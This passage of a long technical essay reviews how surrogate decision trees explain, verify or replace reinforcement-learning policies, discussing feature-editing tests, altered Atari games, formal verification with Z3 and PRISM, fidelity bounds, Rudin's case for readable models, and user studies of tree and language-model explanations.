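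For such claims, Barez and colleagues propose interchange interventions. The experimenter runs the network on one input but replaces part of its internal activity with the activity from another input. If that part represents "the ball is above the paddle", then copying it from a state where the ball is above to one where it is below should change the action as the stand-in predicts. They also call for theoretical bounds on how far a stand-in's computation can differ from the original's, given the accuracy of its reconstruction. Checking a surrogate tree with interchange interventions requires an extra step first, because fitting the tree to actions doesn't link its tests to any part of the network.

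### Changing one feature and querying the policy

For the question of which inputs a policy uses, the most direct test is to change one feature, leave the others alone, and see what the original policy does. In Pong, suppose the player's paddle is at height 100, with the ball and the opponent's paddle both at 120:

| Ball | Opponent's paddle | A policy that follows the ball | A policy that follows the paddle |
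|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | up | up |
| 80 | 120 | down | up |
| 120 | 80 | up | down |

The first row is the kind of state that normal play produces, and it can't distinguish the two policies, but either of the other rows can. The test requires only the policy's action in each edited state, so it needs no retraining or full games. Repeating it over many states gives the share of states in which editing each feature changes the action. Testing features the surrogate ignores is also worthwhile, because it would supply the comparison missing from Sieusahai and Guzdial's test on Atari sprites.

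Changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. A policy that moves up when either the ball or the opponent's paddle is above its own paddle would move up in all three rows. Someone who tried only these edits might conclude that neither object matters, but moving both to 80 would change the action. Testing every pair of features takes many more queries, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical.

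Edited states can also be so unusual that the policy's response to them is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Small edits reduce this risk, but may be too small to change the action. With images, the experimenter has to redraw a moved object in every frame the policy receives, or the object will seem to jump.

Some features can't change independently in the real system. An experimenter can feed a grid controller a false busbar connection while keeping the reported line loads the same, which shows how the controller responds to that input alone. Changing the connection in a working grid would also redirect the power and change the loads, so that experiment would show how the controller and the grid behave together.

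### Altered environments

Changing the environment avoids some of these difficulties, because the game or simulator then produces complete and consistent observations. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this for Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In the Pong version with a lazy opponent, their program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value while the ball is moving towards the player, so the opponent stands still.

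Most of the changes Blüml and colleagues made are meant to make the games easier. Failure on an easier game suggests that an agent learned something other than the intended skill, whereas failure on a harder one may only mean that the agent wasn't good enough. To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, they had about 130 people practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play the original and one altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games. The agents' scores mostly fell, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

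A fall in score shows that the change disturbed something the policy depends on, but not which feature. In Pong the result was convincing because the tree had already pointed to the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues also note that the size of the changes has no common scale, so drops in score are hard to compare between games.

Altered environments can also supply data for fitting the surrogate. In the key-and-door task, starting some episodes at position 6 without the key would add a state where the habitual policy goes right. The rule "Go right if you have the key" would be wrong there, so the tree would also have to test the position. In Pong, recording the policy's actions against a lazy opponent would add states where the two heights that normally move together differ.

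This only works for correlations that someone has thought to break. The researchers had no reason to build a lazy opponent until they saw the odd test in the tree. Random starting positions or random actions can break some correlations that nobody has guessed. Like DAgger, these methods require a safe place to run the agent, and the new states they produce take up leaves in a small tree.

Friedman and colleagues expect that broader data would narrow the gap in some of their experiments, but it may not be enough. A feature that is important in new situations may have only a weak effect in most of the data, and a simplified model would still tend to drop it.

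Researchers can report a surrogate's fidelity separately for states from altered environments held out of the fitting, whatever data they fitted it to. For the key-and-door tree, testing a single start at position 6 would reveal the error. High fidelity in such a test is evidence only about the kinds of change tested. Friedman and colleagues' single-bracket simplification did well on unfamiliar bracket patterns, both long and short, and failed only when the nesting became deeper.

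## Can the surrogate be verified or deployed in the policy's place?

Verifying a policy means proving that it behaves as required in every situation within some range, instead of testing it on a sample. This is much easier for a decision tree than for a network. A proof about the tree applies directly to the system if the tree controls it, but if the network stays in control, someone still has to show that the result holds for the network too.

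### Proving something about a tree

A decision tree divides all possible observations into boxes, one per leaf, and takes the same action everywhere inside a box. If the rules of the task are also simple, a computer can work out what will happen from every starting point at once.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a decision tree extracted by VIPER could never lose a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle eight units long has to keep it from reaching the bottom. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. The ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step, so it can cross the screen and come back within 40 steps. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies again after each return.

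They wrote the opposite claim, that some ball fails to return, as a set of equations and inequalities, and used the Z3 solver to search for numbers that satisfy them all. If none existed, the tree would be safe. But Z3 found some, which showed that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

Bastani and colleagues studied this case and found two repairs. One was to add a test at the top of the tree, so that the tree chooses a safer action in the region where it had chosen badly. The other was to make the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 found no way for the tree to lose, and each check took less than five seconds.

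The repaired tree is therefore safe to use in the toy game, but the proof doesn't cover the network. Bastani and colleagues say in a footnote that the network didn't have the flaw Z3 found, but that they couldn't know whether it had others. The repair also makes the tree a slightly worse guide to the network, because the researchers wrote the added test themselves.

For cart-pole, they proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, which is 0.2 seconds of simulated time, and they used a simplified version of the physics. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tried to prove the same kind of property for 200 steps. Their method works like this:

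1. Start with a box that contains every possible starting state. In cart-pole, each of the four numbers lies between −0.05 and 0.05.
2. Cut the box along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies inside one leaf and has one action. A tree that asks only whether the pole is turning left would cut the first box in half.
3. For each piece, compute a new box that contains every state the action could lead to.
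4. Check whether any new box includes a state where the pole has fallen too far or the cart has left the track. If none does, go back to step 2.

The boxes in step 3 are slightly too large, because the true set of next states is rarely a box. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. To look for real failures, König and colleagues also ran cart-pole from 100 million random starting states.

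None of the 21 trees extracted with VIPER passed the check for all 200 steps, and 20 actually failed from at least one of the sampled starts. One had a nearly perfect average return and failed in only 12 of 100 million episodes. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a failure. Some users could accept that failure rate, but the average return wouldn't reveal it, and neither would a ten-step proof, which the tree passes.

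High return doesn't guarantee other properties either. Bastani and colleagues wanted a cart-pole tree that was *stable*, meaning it brings the pole back to rest after a small disturbance. Their tree and the network it came from both had the maximum return, which only requires keeping the pole from falling, but neither was stable. They had to extract a new tree from a classical controller designed for stability.

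### When the network stays in control

In their drone study, Farooq and Iqbal verified trees in place of the networks that would still fly the drones. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9%. Farooq and Iqbal translated them into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in systems with a finite number of states, and checked 18 properties of a team of five drones, such as "the probability of a collision within 200 steps is at most 1%". The model satisfied 16, including all five about safety.

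This isn't a strict proof even for the trees. A joint model of all five drones would be too large, so PRISM checks each of the ten pairs separately, and their collision probabilities are added. If each pair's probability is right, the sum can't underestimate the team's risk. But each probability relies on a statistical model of how the other drones behave, built from 1,000 recorded runs. The PRISM model also lets each drone deviate at random from its tree's action, to allow for errors in how the tree copies the network.

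Two of the published results also contradict each other. There are three targets, so "at least three targets captured" and "all targets captured" are the same event, and the paper evaluates both over 200 steps. It reports that the first meets its 70% threshold, but that the second has a probability of only 43.8% and fails its 50% threshold.

### Why fidelity alone is no guarantee

A surrogate with 97.9% fidelity may not have nearly the same probability of a collision as the network. One can calculate how much the two probabilities could differ.

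Suppose the surrogate g and the original policy π start in the same state and face the same chance events. If they choose the same action, they reach the same next state, where they again face the same choice. The two runs therefore stay identical until the first disagreement. An event E, such as a collision, can happen in one run and not in the other only if the policies have disagreed at least once. If they disagree with an average probability of ε per step on the states that π visits, the probability of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most Tε. So

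|P_g(E) − P_π(E)| ≤ Tε

The T²ε bound for behaviour cloning comes from the same argument.

For one drone, ε is 0.021 and T is 200, so Tε is 4.2. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound gives no information. Farooq and Iqbal give a one-sided version of the bound and call it vacuous for the same reason.

The underlying problem is that the surrogate disagrees with the policy at least once in nearly every run. If errors were independent, a single drone would complete 200 steps without a disagreement in 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%, of its runs. A team of five makes 1,000 decisions per run, so fewer than one run in a billion would be free of disagreements. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares of runs without disagreements are probably higher.

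The worst case that this loose bound allows can happen. Suppose a network steers into another drone once in every run of 200 steps, and its tree copies every move except that one. The tree's fidelity is 99.5%, and a model checker could correctly prove that the tree never causes a collision, even though the network causes one in every run.

For the bound to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point over 200 steps, ε must be at most 0.00005, a fidelity of at least 99.995%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent test states with no disagreements. These figures are for one drone. For a team of five, the permitted error would be one-fifth as large, and the test would need five times as many states.

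If the surrogate and the network agree in every reachable state, the bound isn't needed, and a proof about one policy also holds for the other. In small tasks, a model checker can establish this agreement, as in Gross and colleagues' experiments. Other tools build the PRISM model without a surrogate by querying the network for its action in each state, but Farooq and Iqbal say these tools are limited to single agents.

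### What the simulation shows

Since the bound was useless, Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with the figures from PRISM:

| Event | Tree model | Networks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Safe distance kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
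| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The three safety figures are all within 0.6 percentage points, and the networks did slightly better than the tree model on every line. The gaps are much larger for the last two events. The paper doesn't give simulation results for the other 12 properties, including two of the five about safety.

Farooq and Iqbal also found that only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and networks happened close to another drone, while 68% happened in areas with at least three other drones within communication range. They think this is why the safety figures match so well. That is plausible, but it doesn't lead to a better bound, because a disagreement far from any other drone can still put the drone on a collision course later.

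The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulation and doesn't depend on the trees. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes, a rate of 0.2%, is enough to conclude with high confidence that the true rate is below 1%. The trees may still help in deciding what to simulate or finding out why something goes wrong. For that purpose, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

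Simulation also has limits. Farooq and Iqbal placed the drones at random, and they note that the results may not hold if the drones start in a cluster or next to the boundary. A test of 10,000 episodes can also easily miss a rare failure, as the cart-pole tree with 12 failures in 100 million shows.

### Verifying the network itself

Researchers can also try to prove properties of the network directly, but in 2018 this was very slow. Bastani and colleagues measured how much the observation in Atari Pong could change before the policy changed its action. This took under three seconds per state for their tree. For a network that took the same named quantities as input, a tool called Reluplex needed between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

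The tools have improved a lot since then, at least for single decisions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe single-decision checks as the most mature kind. A typical check determines whether a robot with an obstacle directly ahead ever chooses to drive forward, across all sensor readings within a given margin of error. The result applies to the policy network itself, so it doesn't depend on a surrogate's fidelity.

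Proofs about whole episodes are much harder because the program has to follow the network and its environment together, and the sets of possible states it computes become less precise with every step. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a policy can pass a check at every step and still end up in an unsafe state, because small errors add up.

A surrogate could help by suggesting rules to check on the policy itself. If a tree shows that the policy brakes whenever an obstacle is close, a verifier can check that rule on the network for a range of inputs. I expect this to be more useful than a long proof about the tree, though it only covers rules that somebody thought to check.

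### Rudin's argument for readable models

If the tree is good enough to run the machine, a simpler solution is to deploy it in place of the policy. Its fidelity to the policy would then no longer matter. The power-grid tree, for example, kept the grid running longer than the controller it imitated.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that deploying an interpretable model in place of a black box should be the normal approach when a lot is at stake. Her paper is about predictive models, mostly in criminal justice and medicine, but her main argument also applies to policies. If an explanation matches the original model completely, the original is unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model only 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has no good reason to trust either the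 explanation or the model. Keeping both also means checking two models for faults instead of one.

Rudin's other main claim is that people give up less accuracy than they think by using a readable model. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each had a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

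- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- someone with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

She proposes a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

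### Replies to Rudin

One reply is that users can often tell when the explanation is wrong. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) fitted simple linear models to a network that assigns billing codes to hospital records. They accept that no such explanation is perfectly faithful, and suggest measuring whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. Users can also check that a linear model agrees with the network on an important prediction before using it to explain that prediction.

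This works for policies too, since anyone with access to both models can compare their actions in the current state. I think it answers the 90% argument as Rudin states it, but it doesn't answer her further point that two models can agree for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model used race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Checking whether the two models' predictions agree wouldn't show whether COMPAS uses race itself.

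Wood-Doughty and colleagues add that a hospital could use the linear models instead of the network if it cares more about explanations than accuracy. In their case, this would greatly reduce accuracy. On one standard measure, where 1 is perfect, the linear models scored 0.33 and the network 0.54. The researchers attribute part of this gap to their linear models not outputting proper probabilities.

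The most important reply for policies is that the original may be the only model that performs well. Ringer and Tokic found that trees with up to 1,024 leaves did almost exactly as well as their networks on several simple tasks. But in Walker2d, where a simulated robot has to walk, the tree's return was 1,815 and the network's was 3,917. Someone who needs the robot to walk well will keep the network, and a surrogate may then be one of the few ways to get an overview of what it does.

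Rudin's rule allows for this, because it applies only if the readable model performs equally well. She had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but her experience was mainly with tables of meaningful features. A policy that receives camera images is a very different case. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey she co-wrote, treats interpretable reinforcement learning as an open challenge.

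The argument also helps less when a black box is already in use and the person studying it can't replace it. ProPublica couldn't make the courts adopt another score, so it could only study the one they had. Fitting a second model was a natural way to begin, even if ProPublica drew too strong a conclusion from the result.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) offers a more philosophical reply, comparing surrogates to the simplified models that scientists use. Cart-pole, for example, assumes a frictionless track, which doesn't exist, but the model still helps people understand how balancing works. The paper adds that users must know where the simplification departs from the truth. Engineers usually know when friction matters, but readers of a surrogate often get only its average fidelity, which doesn't tell them where it goes wrong.

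### Training the tree directly

A readable policy may still be able to perform the task even when a surrogate copies the network poorly, because copying may be a bad way to find such a policy. Several methods therefore train a small tree on the task itself.

For small problems, a solver can find the best decision tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) describes the task and the tree as a single optimisation problem. The solver chooses the tree's tests and the actions in its leaves, subject to the condition that the agent moves between states according to the rules of the task. As it searches, it also computes an upper limit on the return that any tree of that size could reach. A tree that reaches this limit is provably the best.

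The experiments covered 13 problems, with trees limited to seven tests and eight leaves. In eight problems, the tree came close to the best return that any policy could achieve. In seven, the solver proved within two hours that it had found the best tree within this size limit. In 11, the tree did at least as well as a VIPER tree of the same depth, although VIPER had an optimal policy to copy.

The biggest difference relevant to surrogates was on Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice and has to avoid holes. On a 12 × 12 grid, with scores scaled so that random moves get 0 and the optimal policy gets 1, the VIPER tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68. The optimal policy often went through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves to copy the policy's actions there. But the small tree couldn't copy the rest of the policy well enough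 to reach that side, so those leaves were wasted.

In another problem, a robot moves through a 5 × 5 × 5 space. A tree needed 68 tests to copy the perfect policy exactly, but a tree with seven tests performed just as well. So explaining a policy can take a much larger tree than replacing it.

The method requires a complete list of the states and the probabilities of moving between them, and it becomes slow as that list grows. The largest problem was tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states. After two hours, the solver's tree scored 0.43 on it, compared with 0.80 for VIPER.

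*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method for larger tasks, including those with continuous states. SYMPOL trains a tree with PPO, the same algorithm that trains many policy networks. PPO improves a policy through many small adjustments and must calculate which direction would help for each one. The yes/no tests in a tree normally don't provide this information, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing. SYMPOL chooses actions with the ordinary tree, but treats each test as a smooth transition when it computes the adjustments. A network still estimates future rewards during training, but the finished policy is just the tree.

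Marton and colleagues compared this with training a network and then distilling it into a tree. They used a simple form of DAgger for the distillation, after finding that VIPER did about as well for small trees. These are the average returns:

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
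| MountainCar (continuous) | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |

After pruning, the SYMPOL trees had about 50 nodes on average, compared with about 60 and 292 for the two kinds of distilled tree.

The paper uses *information loss* to mean the drop in return from the trained model to the tree that people read. The drop was 3.4 standard deviations for the shallower distilled trees and 2.5 for the deeper ones, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. It was practically zero for SYMPOL, as it has to be, because the trained model is itself the tree that people read.

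A tree can lose no information and still be a bad policy. The SYMPOL tree averaged −57 points in Lunar Lander, where 200 counts as solving the task. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree averaged 233 but was much larger. At least with these methods, a tree small enough to read can't yet land the craft reliably. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which also presents SYMPOL, notes that trees are best suited to tasks with distinct categories, such as the contents of each grid square.

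One such grid task shows the advantage of reading the policy itself. The agent has to walk around lava to reach a goal, and both were always in the same places during training. The SYMPOL tree solved the task every time, but its tests showed that it only followed the wall and avoided stepping into lava, and had never learned to look for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as one would expect from the tree. They then trained a new tree with random positions, and it solved the altered versions too. If they had distilled the tree from a network, they would first have had to find out whether the network also followed the wall.

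### Repairing a tree after a failed proof

König and colleagues combine direct training with verification. They start with a SYMPOL tree and try to prove that it is safe. If the proof fails, they trace the failure back to earlier states and start half of the new training episodes there. Then they try the proof again.

This worked well on the continuous version of MountainCar, where the aim was to prove that the car reaches the flag within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the 12 original trees passed. After up to five rounds of extra training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof. When the extra training used only ordinary starting positions, 46 of 60 runs did, so much of the improvement came from the extra training itself.

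Cart-pole was harder. The average number of steps proven safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree was proven safe for all 200 steps. In most runs, the verifier ran out of memory before reaching 200. The average return also fell from 496 to 423, perhaps because the new training episodes stopped at 200 steps while the test ran for 500.

The same loop could improve a distilled tree that will replace its network. But like pruning by return, it could make the tree a worse explanation of that network.

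## Do people understand the policy better with a surrogate?

Researchers seldom test explanations of agents on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning surveyed by Milani and colleagues included a user study. Some studies test whether people can work out the surrogate's output, others whether they can predict the original policy, and others whether they trust the agent or its explanation. Only better predictions of the original policy show that the surrogate has explained it.

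A reader who follows the surrogate perfectly can still predict the policy wrongly, as happens with the tree for the key-and-door task. The reader's own mistakes usually make matters worse. Suppose there are two actions, a reader works out the tree's action correctly 90% of the time, and the tree has a fidelity of 80%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the policy correctly in

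0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of states, where the second term covers the cases in which the reader's slip happens to cancel the tree's error. If the policy takes one action 80% of the time, someone who has never seen the tree can do better by always naming that action.

A study therefore needs a comparison group that works without the surrogate. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants in a control or an experimental group predict what will happen a few steps later in a strategy game, and a separate questionnaire covers trust. A study also needs some test states where the surrogate and the policy disagree, because otherwise someone who read the tree perfectly would score 100% even if the tree's fidelity was low.

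In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue for using tests like these instead of asking people how well they understood. They also warn that the next action can be too easy to guess, and that predicting it reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach a goal. In another of their tests, people say what would have to change in a state for the agent to act differently. This suits decision trees because a reader can change a feature and follow the tree again, but the correct answer still has to come from the original policy.

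### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for substitutes that a computer can measure. They timed how long each surrogate took to choose an action, to approximate the effort of working out one decision by hand. They also measured the size of each surrogate's program in bytes, to approximate the effort of reading the whole program.

Before scoring, every surrogate was rewritten as plain Python, with each sum and comparison written out. Without this step, surrogates of the same kind got almost the same scores regardless of size, although earlier user studies had found that size matters to readers.

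Time per decision and program size can rank the same surrogates differently. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree contains 384 tests, but if it is balanced, a reader needs only eight or nine of them for any one decision. Trees were more readable than small neural networks when judged by time per decision, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by program size.

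Kohler and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict both measures from seven attributes of each task. The number of inputs was the most important attribute for both, at 80.9 out of 100 for time and 35.5 for size. The second most important was the length of the original policy's episodes for time (11.4), and the margin by which the original policy beat the score that counts as solving the task for size (17.4).

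Part of this result is almost automatic, because a linear rule needs a weight for every input. There were also only 16 tasks, and just three had more than 24 inputs, so a few Atari games could account for much of the effect.

Small surrogates solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in the version with named objects, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. This fits the idea that many inputs make it hard to find a readable policy. However, Seaquest also has 18 actions, while Pong has six, so the number of inputs may not be the only reason.

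Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean. A tree over ReShap's unnamed features runs as fast as a tree of the same shape over a lander's speed and rotation. A processor also multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, while most people find multiplying harder.

Other substitutes for user studies have similar gaps. Ringer and Tokic count leaves to measure how readable a tree is, but acknowledge that people may find a larger tree more readable if its features are clear. They call for user studies to check such measures. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had a language model judge how interpretable their rules were, and left the comparison with human judges to future work.

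### Fifty people and a Ms. Pac-Man tree

To test ReShap, Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four states from the game, and asked which action the tree would choose in each state. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The paper presents the results as charts and gives no average accuracy, time or rating in its text. It concludes that ReShap preserves "human comprehension and trust". The study's design can't support this conclusion about the original policy, because answers counted as correct if they matched what the tree would do, and no group worked without the tree. Participants could also answer by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing whether a ghost was nearby.

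It isn't clear which tree the participants read. According to the paper, the questions are based on the printed tree for the PPO policy. That tree first tests whether F13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give no value for F13. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands (about 6,910, 2,008 and 15,112 in the first question).

The numbers fit the tree in the 2025 paper by Qian, Nguyen and colleagues much better. That tree tests the same three features, with thresholds in the thousands. So the participants may have used the older tree, in which case their answers aren't evidence about the trees in the new paper.

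The printed trees are also cut to three levels. Even if everyone could read them, this wouldn't show that people can read the full trees, which achieved the reported fidelity and return.

The paper also doesn't compare trust in the surrogate with trust in the original policy. Its methods section describes participants watching paired clips of the two and rating their trust in each, but the section on the experiment mentions only the rating of the surrogate tree.

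### Predicting a car from a tree or a text

*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that people can use a tree to predict an agent's actions. The 231 participants watched four short clips of a simulated car on a three-lane highway and, after each clip, chose the car's next moves from five options. They then repeated the task with an explanation of how the car makes decisions.

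Each person received one of four versions of the same rules: a decision tree, a program of if-else statements, a text generated from a template, or a simplified text. People with the tree got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with either text in the regression, which is a large difference for such a short test. No group repeated the task without an explanation, so the results only compare formats.

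However, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and one called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Among people with little background in computer science, the comparison also shifted in favour of the simplified text.

The study is encouraging for trees, but its result is closer to a best case because the tree encoded the car's own policy. A reader who followed the tree correctly would predict the car correctly. With a surrogate of a neural network, the surrogate's errors would also lead readers to wrong predictions, even when they followed it correctly.

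*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) also compares trees with text, and adds maps of feature importance. People preferred text and took longer with trees, but they made fewer mistakes in a row with trees than with text or maps. The paper suggests that a tree makes it easier for people to see why their last decision was wrong and correct their understanding of the agent. It still recommends text for most people because text did better on most of the other measures.

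Explanations can also help people predict what a team of agents will do. In one part of the study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, people saw a map on which the team had failed a task, with an explanation of the conditions it hadn't met. They then had to apply the explanation to a second map. They answered more questions correctly with the paper's explanations than with those from a baseline method, both in this part and on questions about when something happens and what could happen next. The questions about the second map are a better test than most, because people can't answer them by repeating the explanation.

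### Turning a decision path into prose

Since many people prefer text, several researchers have had a language model rewrite the surrogate's rules. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, fitted a decision tree to an agent's recorded actions. For each decision, they gave GPT-4 the path through the tree that led to the action, a description of the task and some examples, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation.

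Zhang and colleagues asked 32 participants which of two explanations was more helpful in ten situations from a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Participants preferred GPT-4's prose to a template that listed the tests on the path, and they didn't prefer explanations written by a human expert to GPT-4's. The researchers didn't test whether any of the explanations helped people predict what the agent would do.

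Another five people could ask GPT-4 follow-up questions. They mostly found this helpful when the agent behaved oddly, for example by exploring every room before rescuing anyone. But GPT-4's answers had the same weakness as the tree. Its prompt stated that a fact missing from the path might be unimportant to the agent. When a user asked why the medic had ignored a victim, GPT-4 suggested that the medic might not have considered the victim. The original policy could have used information about the victim even if the tree didn't.

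A later version of this work, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, adds the missing test. Its 29 participants watched part of a mission and predicted the agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. With the prose based on the tree, the odds of a correct prediction (right answers per wrong answer) were 4.0 times as high as with no explanation, 14.2 times as high as with prose that the language model wrote from samples of the agent's behaviour, and 18.1 times as high as with the template.

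Someone who is right half of the time without help would be right 80% of the time if their odds were four times as high. Together, the three ratios imply that the same person would be right only about 22% of the time with the prose based on samples and 18% with the template. Template explanations of the tree's tests therefore seem to have been worse than no explanation, although this is inferred from the ratios and was not tested separately. One possible reason is that the templates in the 2023 study often listed unhelpful facts, such as that something was "not in room".

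This is the best evidence so far that an explanation built on a surrogate can help people predict an agent's behavior, but it has important limits. The participants were university students, and the agents appear to have followed hand-written strategies, such as exploring first or always clearing rubble immediately. A small tree can copy such strategies much more easily than it can copy a network trained on a difficult task.

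The surrogate did help the language model identify the agent's strategy. In some situations, the agent's action was consistent with both exploring first and rescuing people immediately. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified that strategy in 18 of 20 explanations if it was given the tree's path, and in none without it. Without the path, its explanations described the agent as rescuing people as soon as possible, as a sensible person might.

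But an explanation of one action may not apply to the next. When an agent that put rescuing first was about to finish its immediate task, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in only 40% of cases using an explanation it had written from the path, compared with 65% using one written without any information about the agent's strategy. The path contains the tests that led to the current action, and these may become irrelevant once the task is done.

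### Invented reasons

Language models sometimes add false details, and people are bad at spotting them. In the 2025 study, participants marked anything they thought was factually wrong or illogical, but their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors. The false details also did not significantly affect how accurately participants predicted the agent's behavior. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, reports that they did not significantly affect which explanations people preferred.

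Zhang and colleagues counted such errors in 30 explanations. GPT-4 made fewer when it had the tree's path than when it had five examples of the agent's behaviour or neither, but it still made some.

Errors in an explanation are easier to find when a readable program controls the agent. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a test of two language models' explanations for a robot that runs on a behaviour tree, a structured program of checks and actions. Both models gave reasons that weren't the real causes of the robot's decisions, and the smaller model almost always gave at least one false reason. A neural network has no such program to check the reasons against, so a researcher would have to edit the state and query the policy.

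### Confidence and trust

People's sense that they understand an agent is a poor guide to whether they do. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

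| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence about the next action barely helped people, though they thought they understood it almost as well as the video. They were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers based on it, but only 28% of those answers were right. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

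The reward forecasts helped people mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one that expected negative rewards. People recognised its goal about half the time, but their accuracy for the other three agents was close to chance.

None of the four explanations was a surrogate tree, so the study doesn't show how well a tree would have done. It shows that someone can know an agent's next action without knowing the agent's goal. A tree adds the conditions for each action, which might help, but someone would have to run the same test with a tree to find out. Towers and colleagues also note that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that four questions per explanation is not many.

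Preferences can mislead in the same way. In the 2025 search-and-rescue study, people liked the prose based on samples of behaviour about as much as the prose based on the tree, although the former led to far worse predictions. In interviews, some admitted that it didn't match the agent's strategy, but they accepted it because it could have been true of some other agent.

Trust is harder to interpret than confidence or preference. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that the explanation's format had no significant effect on trust, though it clearly affected how well people predicted the car's behavior. They suspect the stakes didn't feel real because the car was simulated. The experiment also varied whether people first watched a video in which the car finished safely or one in which it crashed. The car followed the same policy in both. Seeing it finish safely improved people's attitude toward the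 agent but had no significant effect on their trust or predictions.

Even a clear rise in trust wouldn't show that an explanation worked. If someone learns from a surrogate tree that a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, they should trust the agent less, at least against an unusual opponent. A more useful study would let people take over from the agent, then count how often they left it alone when it was about to succeed and stepped in when it was about to fail.
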